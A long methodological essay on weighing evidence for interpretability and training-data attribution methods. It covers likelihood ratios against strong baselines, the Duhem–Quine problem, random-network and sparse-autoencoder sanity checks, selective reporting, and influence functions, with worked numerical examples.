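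This is compatible with weak predictivism. An accommodated result may leave us more confident in the data and less confident in the theory. Dellsén thinks both effects are present in most cases, with no obvious way to tell which is larger. He suggests that this may be why historians have found that scientists gave predictions no special weight in several well-known episodes. Accommodation gives a theory more support overall than prediction does when we already know how reliable the theorist's method is but still doubt the data. With an unproven attribution technique, we are unsure of the method, so we can learn something from a forecast.

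The advantage of accommodation nearly disappears when we collected the data ourselves, and Dellsén allows that it may also nearly disappear when other researchers could very easily check the data. His argument should therefore carry little weight for openly published models, since anyone can rerun them on the same prompts. It carries more weight when only the company that built a model can run the test and report how the forecast turned out.

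## How to weigh a forecast for or against a method

Suppose researchers choose 20 edits to a prompt, use a method to forecast whether each edit will change a model's answer, and then run the model. They are right 17 times. How much this should raise our trust in the method depends on how often they would have been right without it.

### The likelihood ratio

To compare two hypotheses, we can divide the probability of the result under one by its probability under the other. This gives the likelihood ratio:

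P(result | the method is useful) / P(result | the rival hypothesis)

A likelihood ratio above 1 favours the method, and one below 1 favours the rival. Under the law of likelihood, the size of the ratio measures the strength of the evidence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*).

Suppose that a useful method gives correct forecasts 85% of the time, and that the rival hypothesis is that its forecasts are no better than coin tosses. If the 20 forecasts succeed or fail independently, the probabilities of exactly 17 successes are

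useful method: 1,140 × 0.85¹⁷ × 0.15³ ≈ 0.243

coin tosses: 1,140 × 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00109

where 1,140 is the number of ways to choose which 17 forecasts succeed. The ratio is about 223. Even a useful method would get exactly 17 right only about a quarter of the time, but this doesn't weaken the evidence, because only the comparison matters. Multiplying our earlier odds by the ratio gives the new odds. Someone who gave the method a 20% chance of being useful (odds of 0.25) should now give it about 98%.

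But a coin flip is a weak baseline, because many edits have obvious effects. Suppose a person who reads only the prompt and the answer can forecast 70% of the results correctly. If the method adds nothing to this, the probability of 17 successes is 1,140 × 0.7¹⁷ × 0.3³ ≈ 0.0716, and the ratio falls to about 3.4. The same record then raises a prior probability of 20% to only about 46%.

The number 1,140 cancels out of the ratio, so we can also do the sum one forecast at a time. Against the 70% baseline, each success multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21, and each failure multiplies them by 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. It takes between three and four successes to make up for one failure. With 14 successes and 6 failures, the ratio is

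(0.85/0.70)¹⁴ × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.24

so the evidence is about four to one against the method. A coin would get 14 or more right less than 6% of the time, so researchers who compared the method only with chance might report this as a promising result.

| Accuracy of the baseline | Ratio for 17 correct | Ratio for 14 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 223 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 20 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 3.4 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.42 |

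How strongly a record supports a method therefore depends largely on the baseline. When the baseline is right 80% of the time, 20 forecasts can hardly distinguish it from a method that is right 85% of the time. Against the 70% baseline, the researchers would need nearly 90 forecasts, at the same success rate, to get the ratio of 223 that they got with 20 against the coin.

### Measuring the baseline

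A method's uplift is its gain in accuracy over the baseline. Researchers should give both forecasters the same tests, since a baseline measured on harder tests will make the method look better than it is. Suppose the method gets 17 of the 20 right and the reader gets 14. They might both be right on 13, the method alone on 4, the reader alone on 1, and neither on 2. Only the five tests that exactly one of them got right help decide which is better. If the two were equally accurate, the method would still win at least four of those five about 19% of the time. It is more efficient to look for tests on which the two forecasts differ before running any.

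We learn very little from a method's success rate without a comparison to simple baselines, which can be surprisingly strong. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data with alternatives that do no attribution. On some tasks, the alternatives, such as language-model classifiers, matched or beat the attribution methods.

The 85% in the calculation is also an assumption, and researchers have to choose it before they see the results. With 14 successes, the ratio against a coin is 1.2. Replacing 85% with 70% afterwards, because it fits the record better, raises the ratio to 5.2 without any new evidence. Mayo makes this objection to the law of likelihood in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), arguing that someone who hunts for a good fit can easily find some hypothesis that the data favour.

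Claiming only that the method is better than the baseline avoids choosing a single success rate, but we must then decide how plausible each higher rate is before we can calculate the probability of the result. If we treat every rate from 70% to 100% as equally plausible, the ratio for 17 successes against the 70% baseline is about 2.0 instead of 3.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some statisticians reject such calculations as too subjective. Ratios may also not be comparable between studies. Ian Hacking, who formulated the law, later argued that a given ratio need not represent the same strength of evidence in every application. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) accepts the problem but argues that calibration can solve it. It seems safest to use the ratio as a rough guide and publish the individual forecasts so readers can apply their own assumptions.

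Assuming independence probably causes more trouble in practice. If 10 of the 20 edits are rewordings of a single edit, they will tend to succeed or fail together, so counting them as 10 separate results greatly exaggerates the evidence.

### What a failed forecast refutes

A forecast depends on more than the method being tested. When researchers replaced the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with California features and forecast that it would answer Sacramento, they also relied on a particular explanation of how the model found Austin, an assumption about what such a replacement does, and their equipment working correctly. If the model had still answered Austin, any of these could have been at fault.

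The physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in the early twentieth century, and W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge, so philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine problem. A failed experiment shows that at least one assumption behind the forecast is wrong, but, in Duhem's words, "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory implied, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist and the error was in Newton's theory.

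For an interpretability method there are four main places to look for the fault:

| Possible fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The method | It often picks out the wrong documents | Apply it to a model whose behaviour has a known cause |
| This explanation | The method usually works but went wrong here | Test other forecasts from the same explanation, and other explanations |
| The step from score to forecast | The score measures something other than the effect of removal | Try other kinds of removal |
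| The experiment | The change did not take effect, or noise hid the result | Run controls and repeat the test |

A Bayesian calculation shows why the checks matter. Suppose we give an explanation a 70% chance of being right and, independently, the experiment a 60% chance of working as intended. If the explanation is right and the experiment works, the forecast must succeed; otherwise it has a 50% chance of failing. A failure lowers the probability that the explanation is right to 48% and the probability that the experiment worked to 31%, so it counts more against the experiment than against the explanation. Now suppose the researchers had first tested the procedure on a change whose effect they already knew, and the result had raised their confidence in the experiment to 90%. The same failure would then lower the probability that the explanation is right to 19%.

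In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), Michael Strevens objects that the standard Bayesian way of dividing the blame begs the question against anyone who thinks the problem has no solution. He offers a different Bayesian solution. Whether or not his solution works, the arithmetic above doesn't justify the 60% or the 90%. Controls give us a reason for such numbers that doesn't depend on how much we like the explanation.

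Researchers can also use a negative control, such as removing random training examples to see how much a model changes anyway. Repeating a forecast under varied conditions further narrows down why it failed. In Dhawan's fly-vision network, scores that gave poor forecasts for one kind of removal gave good ones for another, which suggests that the error lay in how the scores were turned into forecasts. Failures with every kind of removal and in every model would suggest that the method itself was at fault.

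Influence functions estimate, from a single trained model, how removing one training example would change the model's parameters. Earlier researchers had retrained neural networks without the example, found that the estimates were often badly wrong, and called the technique fragile. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the mismatch between the estimates and the retrained networks into five parts. Two are approximation errors, from treating a curve as a straight line and from solving a large set of equations inexactly. For most networks these were at least ten times smaller than the rest.

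The other three parts arise because the calculation differs from retraining. Retraining usually starts from random parameters, whereas the estimate starts from the trained ones. The calculation also includes a term that keeps the parameters near their current values. If the original model had not finished training, retraining can also show the effect of training for longer. The estimates closely matched a different quantity, roughly the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's outputs close to what they were.

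Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a quantity other than the effect of retraining, so the error was in using the scores to forecast that effect. Their diagnosis is convincing because they measured each part of the mismatch separately. But they defined the new quantity after the old forecasts had failed, and chose it to match what the technique computes. Agreement with it shows that the approximations are good, which may be enough for finding mislabelled examples but doesn't help someone who needs to know what retraining would do.

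To see whether a method is at fault, researchers can give a model knowledge that has only one possible source. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on documents about imaginary functions and sorting rules, then asked it about them. They measured recall, the share of the relevant documents that a method placed at the top of its ranking. On the functions, recall for the method TRAK fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. Increasing the number of facts had a weaker effect. Because only one thing changed at a time and the right answers were certain, these falls in recall are hard to explain by anything other than a fault in the method.

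Even when a failed forecast counts against a method, part of the method may be sound. Many of these techniques compare gradients, the directions in which training on a text would push the model's parameters. Yu and colleagues found that the useful signal came from a few words in each document, and that averaging over all the words obscured it. In one test, a simple gradient comparison had a recall of 0.01. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words) raised this to 0.30, changing the formula for the gradient raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00. The original failure therefore counted against two scoring choices, not against comparing gradients as such. On a separate benchmark, the new formula still helped, but counting only the top tokens made little difference, so limiting the tokens may suit some documents better than others.

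### One explanation and the method behind it

Suppose all 20 prompt edits test the same explanation, such as that the model's answer depends on one particular sentence. Seventeen successes would be good evidence for that explanation but much weaker evidence for the method, because a poor method can find a good explanation once, and that explanation will then produce many correct forecasts. If a useful method finds the right explanation 85% of the time and the baseline finds it 70% of the time, then even being certain that this one explanation is right multiplies the odds in the method's favour by only 1.21.

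To test the method, researchers would do better to take one forecast from each of 20 explanations and to choose the behaviours by a rule fixed beforehand. Each explanation then gets only slight support, but together the forecasts show how often the method is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roger White compares a theorist to an archer, who may aim at the truth more or less reliably. Judging an archer's reliability takes many shots, because one hit shows only that a single shot was good.

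A successful forecast also supports every other explanation that implied the same result, as with the two readings of the neuron in the translation system. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls this underdetermination and argues that it is inherent in reasoning from limited evidence. In the worst case, incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence, and only further assumptions can decide between them.

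A forecast can also fail on only some kinds of input. Lee and colleagues describe a feature that seemed to control a model's refusals on chat-formatted text but failed to generalise to ordinary web text. This refutes the claim that the feature controls refusals everywhere, but a claim limited to chat might survive. Researchers who narrow a claim after a failure need new forecasts to support the narrower version.

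### Agreement with an outside forecast

Suppose a company trains a model on 100 documents, and an expert who has not used the method names five of them as responsible for one of the model's answers. The method ranks all 100, and its top ten includes at least three of the expert's five.

There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five documents from 100. Of these, 480,600 include exactly three of the method's top ten, 18,900 include four and 252 include all five. The chance of at least three matches, if the expert's choices have nothing to do with the method's, is therefore

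(480,600 + 18,900 + 252) / 75,287,520 ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.7%. If a useful method would agree this well 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio against chance is about 120.

But the expert probably chose documents that mention the subject of the answer, and a plain keyword search would find many of the same ones. BM25, the usual search of this kind, scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) points out that BM25 makes no use of the model. If such a search would match three of the expert's five documents 60% of the time, the ratio drops from 120 to about 1.3, and agreement is almost no evidence that the method reveals anything about the model.

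For agreement to count, the researchers should fix the method, its settings and the length of the list before they see the expert's choices, and the expert should choose without seeing the ranking. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want, even after other methods gave negative results. Honest researchers can do much the same by trying many variants and keeping the best.

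The method must also have been able to give a result that contradicts the forecast. Some earlier studies used shared words to narrow down the candidate documents before applying an attribution method, which guarantees some agreement with any forecaster who looks for the same words. The number of candidates also matters. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested TRAK on finding sentences that state a given fact. The score for each fact is 1 if such a sentence ranks first, one half if the highest-ranked one is second, and so on. TRAK averaged 0.401 across the facts when it searched for the sentences among 300 distractors, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

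Finally, agreement between the expert and the method should not count as support if they could have agreed for unrelated reasons. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false and multiple choice. The gradients for different benchmarks were fairly similar when the answers had the same kind of format (about 0.4, where 1 is identical), but the similarity was about zero for the same benchmark in different kinds of format. Tests of factual knowledge are often multiple choice, so an expert looking for knowledge and a method responding to format could pick the same documents. To show whether the gradient depends on format or content, the data must vary the two separately.

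Word overlap is a similar shortcut. When Jiao and colleagues paraphrased documents so that they shared fewer words with the queries, BM25 did worse than attribution methods, although it had beaten them in earlier studies. BM25 did well throughout Yu and colleagues' tests because the names of the imaginary functions identified the relevant documents. When Yu's team added documents that resembled the queries but contained no answers, TRAK's recall fell to nearly zero. A test that counts agreement as evidence should include such decoys and use a word search as the baseline.

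### When the outside forecast is wrong

Chang and colleagues ran a test that bears on the intuitive idea that a model learns a fact mainly from documents that state it. For each of 5,415 facts, they took the top ten sentences from each method, gave a language model with 8 billion parameters one extra training step on each sentence separately, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The average increase was 0.41% for sentences chosen by BM25, 0.52% for sentences already labelled as stating the fact, and 0.90% for sentences chosen by their own attribution method, TrackStar, although far fewer of TrackStar's sentences stated the fact.

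An expert who named the fact-stating sentences would therefore have been wrong about which sentences move the model most, but may still have been right about which ones taught it the fact. A model that has already learned a fact from a sentence may gain little from seeing it again. The test also somewhat favours TrackStar, because the method estimates the effect of adding an example to training. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's selections came closer to the fact-stating sentences as models grew larger and trained for longer, so the expert's forecast may be more accurate for stronger models.

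We can include the chance of the expert being wrong in the likelihood ratio. Let q be the probability that the expert is right about the model. Suppose that a faithful method matches a correct expert 80% of the time and an incorrect one only by chance. The probability of agreement is then

q × 0.8 + (1 − q) × 0.007

If q is 0.9, the probability of agreement is 0.72. A word search agrees 60% of the time, so the ratio is 1.2 and agreement counts slightly in the method's favour. If q is 0.5, the probability of agreement is 0.40 and the ratio is 0.67. Agreement then counts slightly against the method, because an unreliable expert and a word search tend to make the same mistakes, which a faithful method should not repeat.

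Disagreement with the unreliable expert would favour the method over the word search by about 1.5 to 1. But a method that ranked documents at random would disagree even more often, so disagreement alone can't show that a method has found something the expert missed. Chang and colleagues' results include both kinds of disagreement. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top document was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the name. For the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top document was an advertisement for a podcast about games and comics, which is probably noise.

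To tell these cases apart, the company can test the documents on which the expert and the method disagree. In the example of 100 documents, it could retrain the model several times each without the expert's choices, without the method's, and without the same number of random documents. If removing the expert's choices changes the answer no more than removing random documents does, the company should stop counting disagreement with the expert against the method. The test supports the method only if removing the method's choices changes the answer more than removing random documents does.

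## Agreement with known results, and how methods come to be fitted to it

Most published evidence for interpretability methods doesn't involve a forecast. Researchers apply a method to a model, look at what it picks out, and report that the result makes sense or matches something they already knew.

Genomics has the clearest record of this practice. Researchers train models on DNA and use attribution methods to look for the stretches of a sequence that matter. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, surveyed 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025, which they found by searching abstracts for terms such as "SHAP" and "genome". They used a language model to record which methods each paper used, how it checked the results, and what successes and failures it reported. One of them labelled 100 papers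 by hand, and the labels matched the language model's 98% of the time.

Of these papers, 86% used a single interpretability method. Nearly half checked its results by eye, and fewer than 3% did laboratory experiments. In most papers, the researchers showed only one to three cases in which the explanation matched known biology, and they typically did not say whether they had examined other cases or found any that failed to match.

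Zhou and colleagues tested five attribution methods on three models trained to recognise where certain proteins attach to DNA, to show how little a few examples prove. The proteins attach at short patterns called motifs, which earlier experiments had located in more than 88,000 of the DNA sequences. In each sequence, the researchers marked the stretch with the highest total attribution score and measured its overlap with the motif. On one of the models, the median overlap for the protein CTCF was above 50% with every method. For MAX, which they had chosen as another easy case, it was between 20% and 40%. For SP1 and TBP, most sequences had almost no overlap, yet it was still easy to find a few that looked like successes.

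Low overlap doesn't prove that the explanations were wrong about the models. SP1 binds to DNA that is rich in G and C, so a model could do well by responding to their proportion, and a faithful explanation would then miss the motif. Known biology may therefore be a bad forecast of the model's behaviour here. The disagreement between methods is harder to excuse. The average rank correlation between their scores was below 0.4 for every pair of methods and about zero for some. Scores from different methods can mean different things, but a biologist who uses only one method can't tell how much the explanation depends on that choice.

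### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the emotions. The scanner divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested them without correcting for the number of tests.

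*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. Its test is to run the whole analysis on a system that certainly lacks the mechanism in question and see whether it still produces an explanation. The simplest such system is a neural network with random parameters. The paper cites studies in which saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders gave plausible explanations of random networks. So did circuit discovery, which looks for the small part of a network that carries out a task, and causal abstraction, which matches a network's internals to a simpler algorithm.

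The paper's own example uses a randomised copy of the language model BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of the network's activity correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. As in the salmon study, the error is running many tests without correcting for their number, and a standard correction should remove these correlations.

A probe trained on the random network's activity also did better than chance, and the correction doesn't help here. The activity does contain information about sentiment, because the words of the review go into the network and random layers preserve some trace of them. The probe shows that sentiment can be read from the activity, but not that the network computed it.

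### Random networks as a control

For attribution methods, this control goes back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported the scrambled-parameter experiments that Morcos and Leavitt recount. Adebayo and colleagues randomised a trained image classifier's parameters layer by layer, starting at the top, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a map is the same for both networks, it can't be explaining what the normally trained network learned about the relation between images and labels.

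Simple gradient maps, which show how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score, changed as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes gradients back through the network, hardly changed. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the classification, the maps stayed similar, and a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

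Later work narrowed these verdicts. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks and found that the results depended on how the experimenter drew the random parameters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that they also depend on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a map that follows its outlines will highlight that object whether or not the network has learned anything. The paper therefore used pictures containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, because its maps highlighted the object that determined each network's answer and looked different for a random network. Its maps therefore contain some information about the model, though a person may be unable to see it in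 the map of an ordinary photograph.

Researchers have since applied the control to sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activity in terms of a large dictionary of features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on their randomised copies. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which words in new examples activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the randomised models as for the trained ones.

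Features in random networks tended to respond to one word or piece of a word, while those in trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that such a description may be accurate, since a random network still preserves some of the structure of its input. But a high score is not evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned.

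Other measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. In *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, probes on Pythia-1B's activations were 94% accurate when the model was trained and 84% when its weights were random. Autoencoders also did better on the trained model by most measures. But they scored higher on the random model on one measure, which tests whether removing features affects one concept without affecting others. *SAEBench* cautions that its measures were meant for comparing autoencoders on the same model.

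Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. One version fixed the directions that represent the features at random values, another did the same to the weights that determine when each feature activates, and a third let the directions change but kept them fairly close to their random starting points. These baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fitted the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing what the model knows.

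The third baseline is less random than it sounds, because training can still change its directions a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, where 1 means identical. A direction that meets this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction entirely unrelated to the starting point. Even so, the results show that a high score on these measures is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

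### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. On this view, an explanation is a simplified model of the network, and its purpose is to answer a stated set of questions, including questions about what would happen if someone changed the network's internals. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

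where e is the explanation and D measures how far apart two answers are. Researchers should say which questions they have in mind, report how uncertain the estimate is, and test it against rival hypotheses about the network.

For the rival hypothesis that the network is random, the test is simple. Researchers apply the same method to B randomised copies of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

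With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even this few copies can give a result below the usual 5% threshold.

When the paper applied this test with 100 random copies, some familiar findings weakened. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Probes for parts of speech beat the copies only in the middle layers. A third experiment re-examined evidence that language models represent geography, using probes that estimate places' coordinates from their names. The researchers kept the trained model's initial word representations and randomised only the layers above them. The initial representations already accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and probes could still recover about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's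 final layers did clearly better, so the original finding held, but the layers had contributed much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Beating a random network is a weak test of an explanation, as the paper acknowledges, because several incompatible explanations may all pass it. Suppose a network has an input X that is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B that each copy X, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that includes only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does one that includes only B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle which to choose, because the two are equally simple.

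Interventions can distinguish these explanations. If someone sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, but the explanation that leaves out A implies that it will stay at 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the explanation that leaves out B in the same way, so only the explanation that includes both units fits both results. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

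One objection is that these failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will avoid them. The paper replies that many of the fixes proposed so far, such as limiting a probe's complexity or adding random baselines, are statistical ones that researchers introduced case by case. The paper doesn't hold exploratory work to the same standard. It can't prevent researchers from choosing questions that favour their explanation, and only requires them to report the choice.

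### Five ways to fit a method to known results

Developers can fit a method to a known answer while they are still building it. In 2022, researchers identified by hand a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small that works out the indirect object of a sentence. Suppose someone building an automatic circuit-finder adjusts its threshold until it recovers this circuit. The recovery is then little evidence that the tool would work on a circuit nobody has mapped, because the threshold was chosen to fit the known one. In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) describe this as leakage between creating a method and evaluating it. They warn that it can happen even if the developers never run the method on the test data, because knowing what the data are like can influence the design. In their survey of 115 biostatistics articles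 that evaluated methods, 106 evaluated a method proposed in the same article.

Researchers may also choose the layer or the measure after seeing the results. A network with 24 layers, two ways of removing a component and three measures of success allows 144 analyses, any of which might look reasonable. The choice can reverse the conclusion, as Adebayo and colleagues found for Integrated Gradients, where the result depended on whether they kept or ignored the signs of the attributions. Morcos and Leavitt warn that judging pictures by eye adds still more freedom, because researchers can see whatever they expect. Morcos and Leavitt cite one study in which saliency maps did not help people forecast a model's answers to questions about images, and another in which the maps helped only slightly.

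Selective reporting can mislead readers even if every analysis was fixed beforehand. The genomics survey suggests that it is normal in at least one field, and Lange and colleagues say that researchers sometimes drop datasets or competing methods from a comparison after seeing the results. An example is stronger evidence if the researchers say how they chose it, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

Reusing a benchmark can fit methods to it without anyone deciding to do so. If a method does well on the benchmark, its developers publish it and others build on it, while methods that do badly tend to disappear. After several rounds, the surviving methods have been selected partly by their scores on the benchmark that is supposed to test them. Lange and colleagues cite a survey of 215 machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2010, in which 64% took their datasets from the same repository. A later analysis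 of 26,691 papers found that research communities increasingly relied on a small number of datasets.

Finally, researchers may form a hypothesis after seeing the result and present it as if they had held it all along. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". It is often unintentional, since people easily persuade themselves that they expected what they found. Only one of the 115 articles in Lange and colleagues' survey stated its hypotheses explicitly, although many described their results "as expected".

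An interpretability researcher does something similar when they look at the texts that most activate a feature, decide that it represents legal language, and then present the same texts as confirmation. Lange and colleagues stress that exploring data this way is valuable. It misleads only when someone reports it as a test.

Vague hypotheses make it easier to fit a method to known results. Morcos and Leavitt describe a researcher who reasons that if neurons specialising in particular features are important, a network should contain some. A search through thousands of neurons will nearly always find a few. A stronger hypothesis is that silencing the neurons that respond to curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that the reduction will be larger for more selective neurons. Experiments can refute hypotheses of this kind. One well-known study found a single neuron whose activity tracked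 the sentiment of a text, but when other researchers removed it, the network could detect sentiment almost as well as before.

### The best of ten

The effect of selection is easy to calculate. Return to the example of 20 prompt edits and a reader who forecasts 70% of the results correctly, and suppose that a method is useless in the sense that it does no better than this reader. Its chance of getting 17 or more right is the sum of its chances of getting exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 right:

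0.0716 + 0.0278 + 0.0068 + 0.0008 ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. Now suppose the researchers try ten variants, perhaps five layers with two ways of removing a component, and that all ten are useless. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets 17 or more right is

1 − (1 − 0.107)¹⁰ ≈ 0.68

Researchers who report only the best variant of a method that adds nothing have about a two-in-three chance of announcing a success rate of at least 85%.

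This makes the evidence much weaker. A variant that is right 85% of the time scores 17 or more about 65% of the time. If the researchers had chosen one variant beforehand, such a score would be about six times as likely from a useful variant as from a useless one. If they report only that the best of ten scored 17 or more, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.68, or about 1.5, because no probability can exceed 1.

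Real variants usually resemble one another and tend to succeed or fail together, which brings the 68% closer to 11%. But researchers may try many more than ten variants and may not keep count. Correcting for the selection requires knowing which variants they tried.

A simpler solution is to test the winning variant on 20 new edits, where a useless variant again has only an 11% chance of scoring 17 or more. Preregistration also solves the problem, because researchers choose the variant before anyone sees the results. In a random-network test, researchers can instead repeat the whole search on every random copy and compare the trained network's best score with each copy's.

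### When a check against known results is severe

Retrospective checks take little compute. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several of its controls take no more compute than a single run of the model, and none requires retraining when the method is applied to a finished model. Retraining a large model to test a method would be wasteful if the method gives the same explanation when the model's parameters are random.

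Known results can also refute a method. Adebayo and colleagues used familiar images and standard networks, and their result still counted against using Guided Backpropagation to find errors in a model. A check is severe if a method that failed to reflect the model would probably fail it. A check against a well-known fact can be severe, but only if the developers didn't use the fact to tune the method and a simpler procedure that ignores the model, such as an edge detector or a word search, would be unlikely to pass.

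Models with planted mechanisms can meet these conditions. The experimenter knows the right answer because they planted the mechanism, as Yu and colleagues did by training a model on documents about imaginary functions. The experimenter can also plant new mechanisms after the developers have finished the method, so these can't have influenced its design.

Korznikov and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoders by replacing a model's internal activity with artificial data. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions to serve as the true features, and made each data point by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on the data and counted how many true features each recovered.

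When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. Yet these three found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. An autoencoder could therefore account for much of the variation with almost entirely the wrong features, but it could hardly match thousands of random directions by luck, so recovering the features was a much more severe test.

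A planted answer is useful only if the artificial case resembles the real one. *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* planted motifs in simulated DNA and found that a method based on GradCAM, a coarser kind of gradient map, did badly, although an earlier study had reported good results on simpler simulated data. Korznikov and colleagues also built their data by assuming that a model's activity is a sum of separate features, which may not be true of real models.

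They also gave every autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once. Three kinds failed even with this help, which counts more heavily against them. TopK's success is less impressive because of it, since nobody knows those numbers for a real language model. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in practice, TopK recovered only 43% of all features and the other three kinds between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the features the autoencoders found were common, so an engineer looking for a rare behaviour would probably have missed it.

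## Forecasting the effect of removing training data

Planting a mechanism in a model gives researchers a known answer to check an attribution method against, but only in an artificial case. They can get such an answer for an ordinary model by removing some training examples, retraining the model and seeing how its output changes. If they use the method to forecast that change before retraining, the result can refute the forecast.

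### Influence functions and datamodels

These forecasts give each training example a weight, which is 1 if the example counts normally in training and 0 if it is absent. The trained model and its outputs depend on these weights. An influence function is the rate at which an output changes as one example's weight moves slightly away from 1. The forecast for removing that example assumes the output keeps changing at the same rate until the weight reaches 0.

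Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the model is their average, 5. If the 9 has weight w, the average is (6 + 9w)/(2 + w), and its slope at w = 1 is 12/9, or about 1.33. Removing the 9 reduces w from 1 to 0, so the forecast is 5 − 1.33 = 3.67. The actual average of 2 and 4 is 3. The forecast correctly predicts a drop, but of 1.33 instead of 2, because the average does not change linearly with w. With a thousand numbers instead of three, the error would be close to zero.

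Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions from statistics into deep learning in 2017. Up to a constant factor, the score of a training example z for a test example q is

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on an example. The gradient ∇L(z) describes the push that z gives the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, records how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse turns the push into a shift of the parameters, which is larger where the loss is flat. Multiplying by ∇L(q) turns the shift into a change in the loss on q. A positive score forecasts that removing z will make the model do worse on q.

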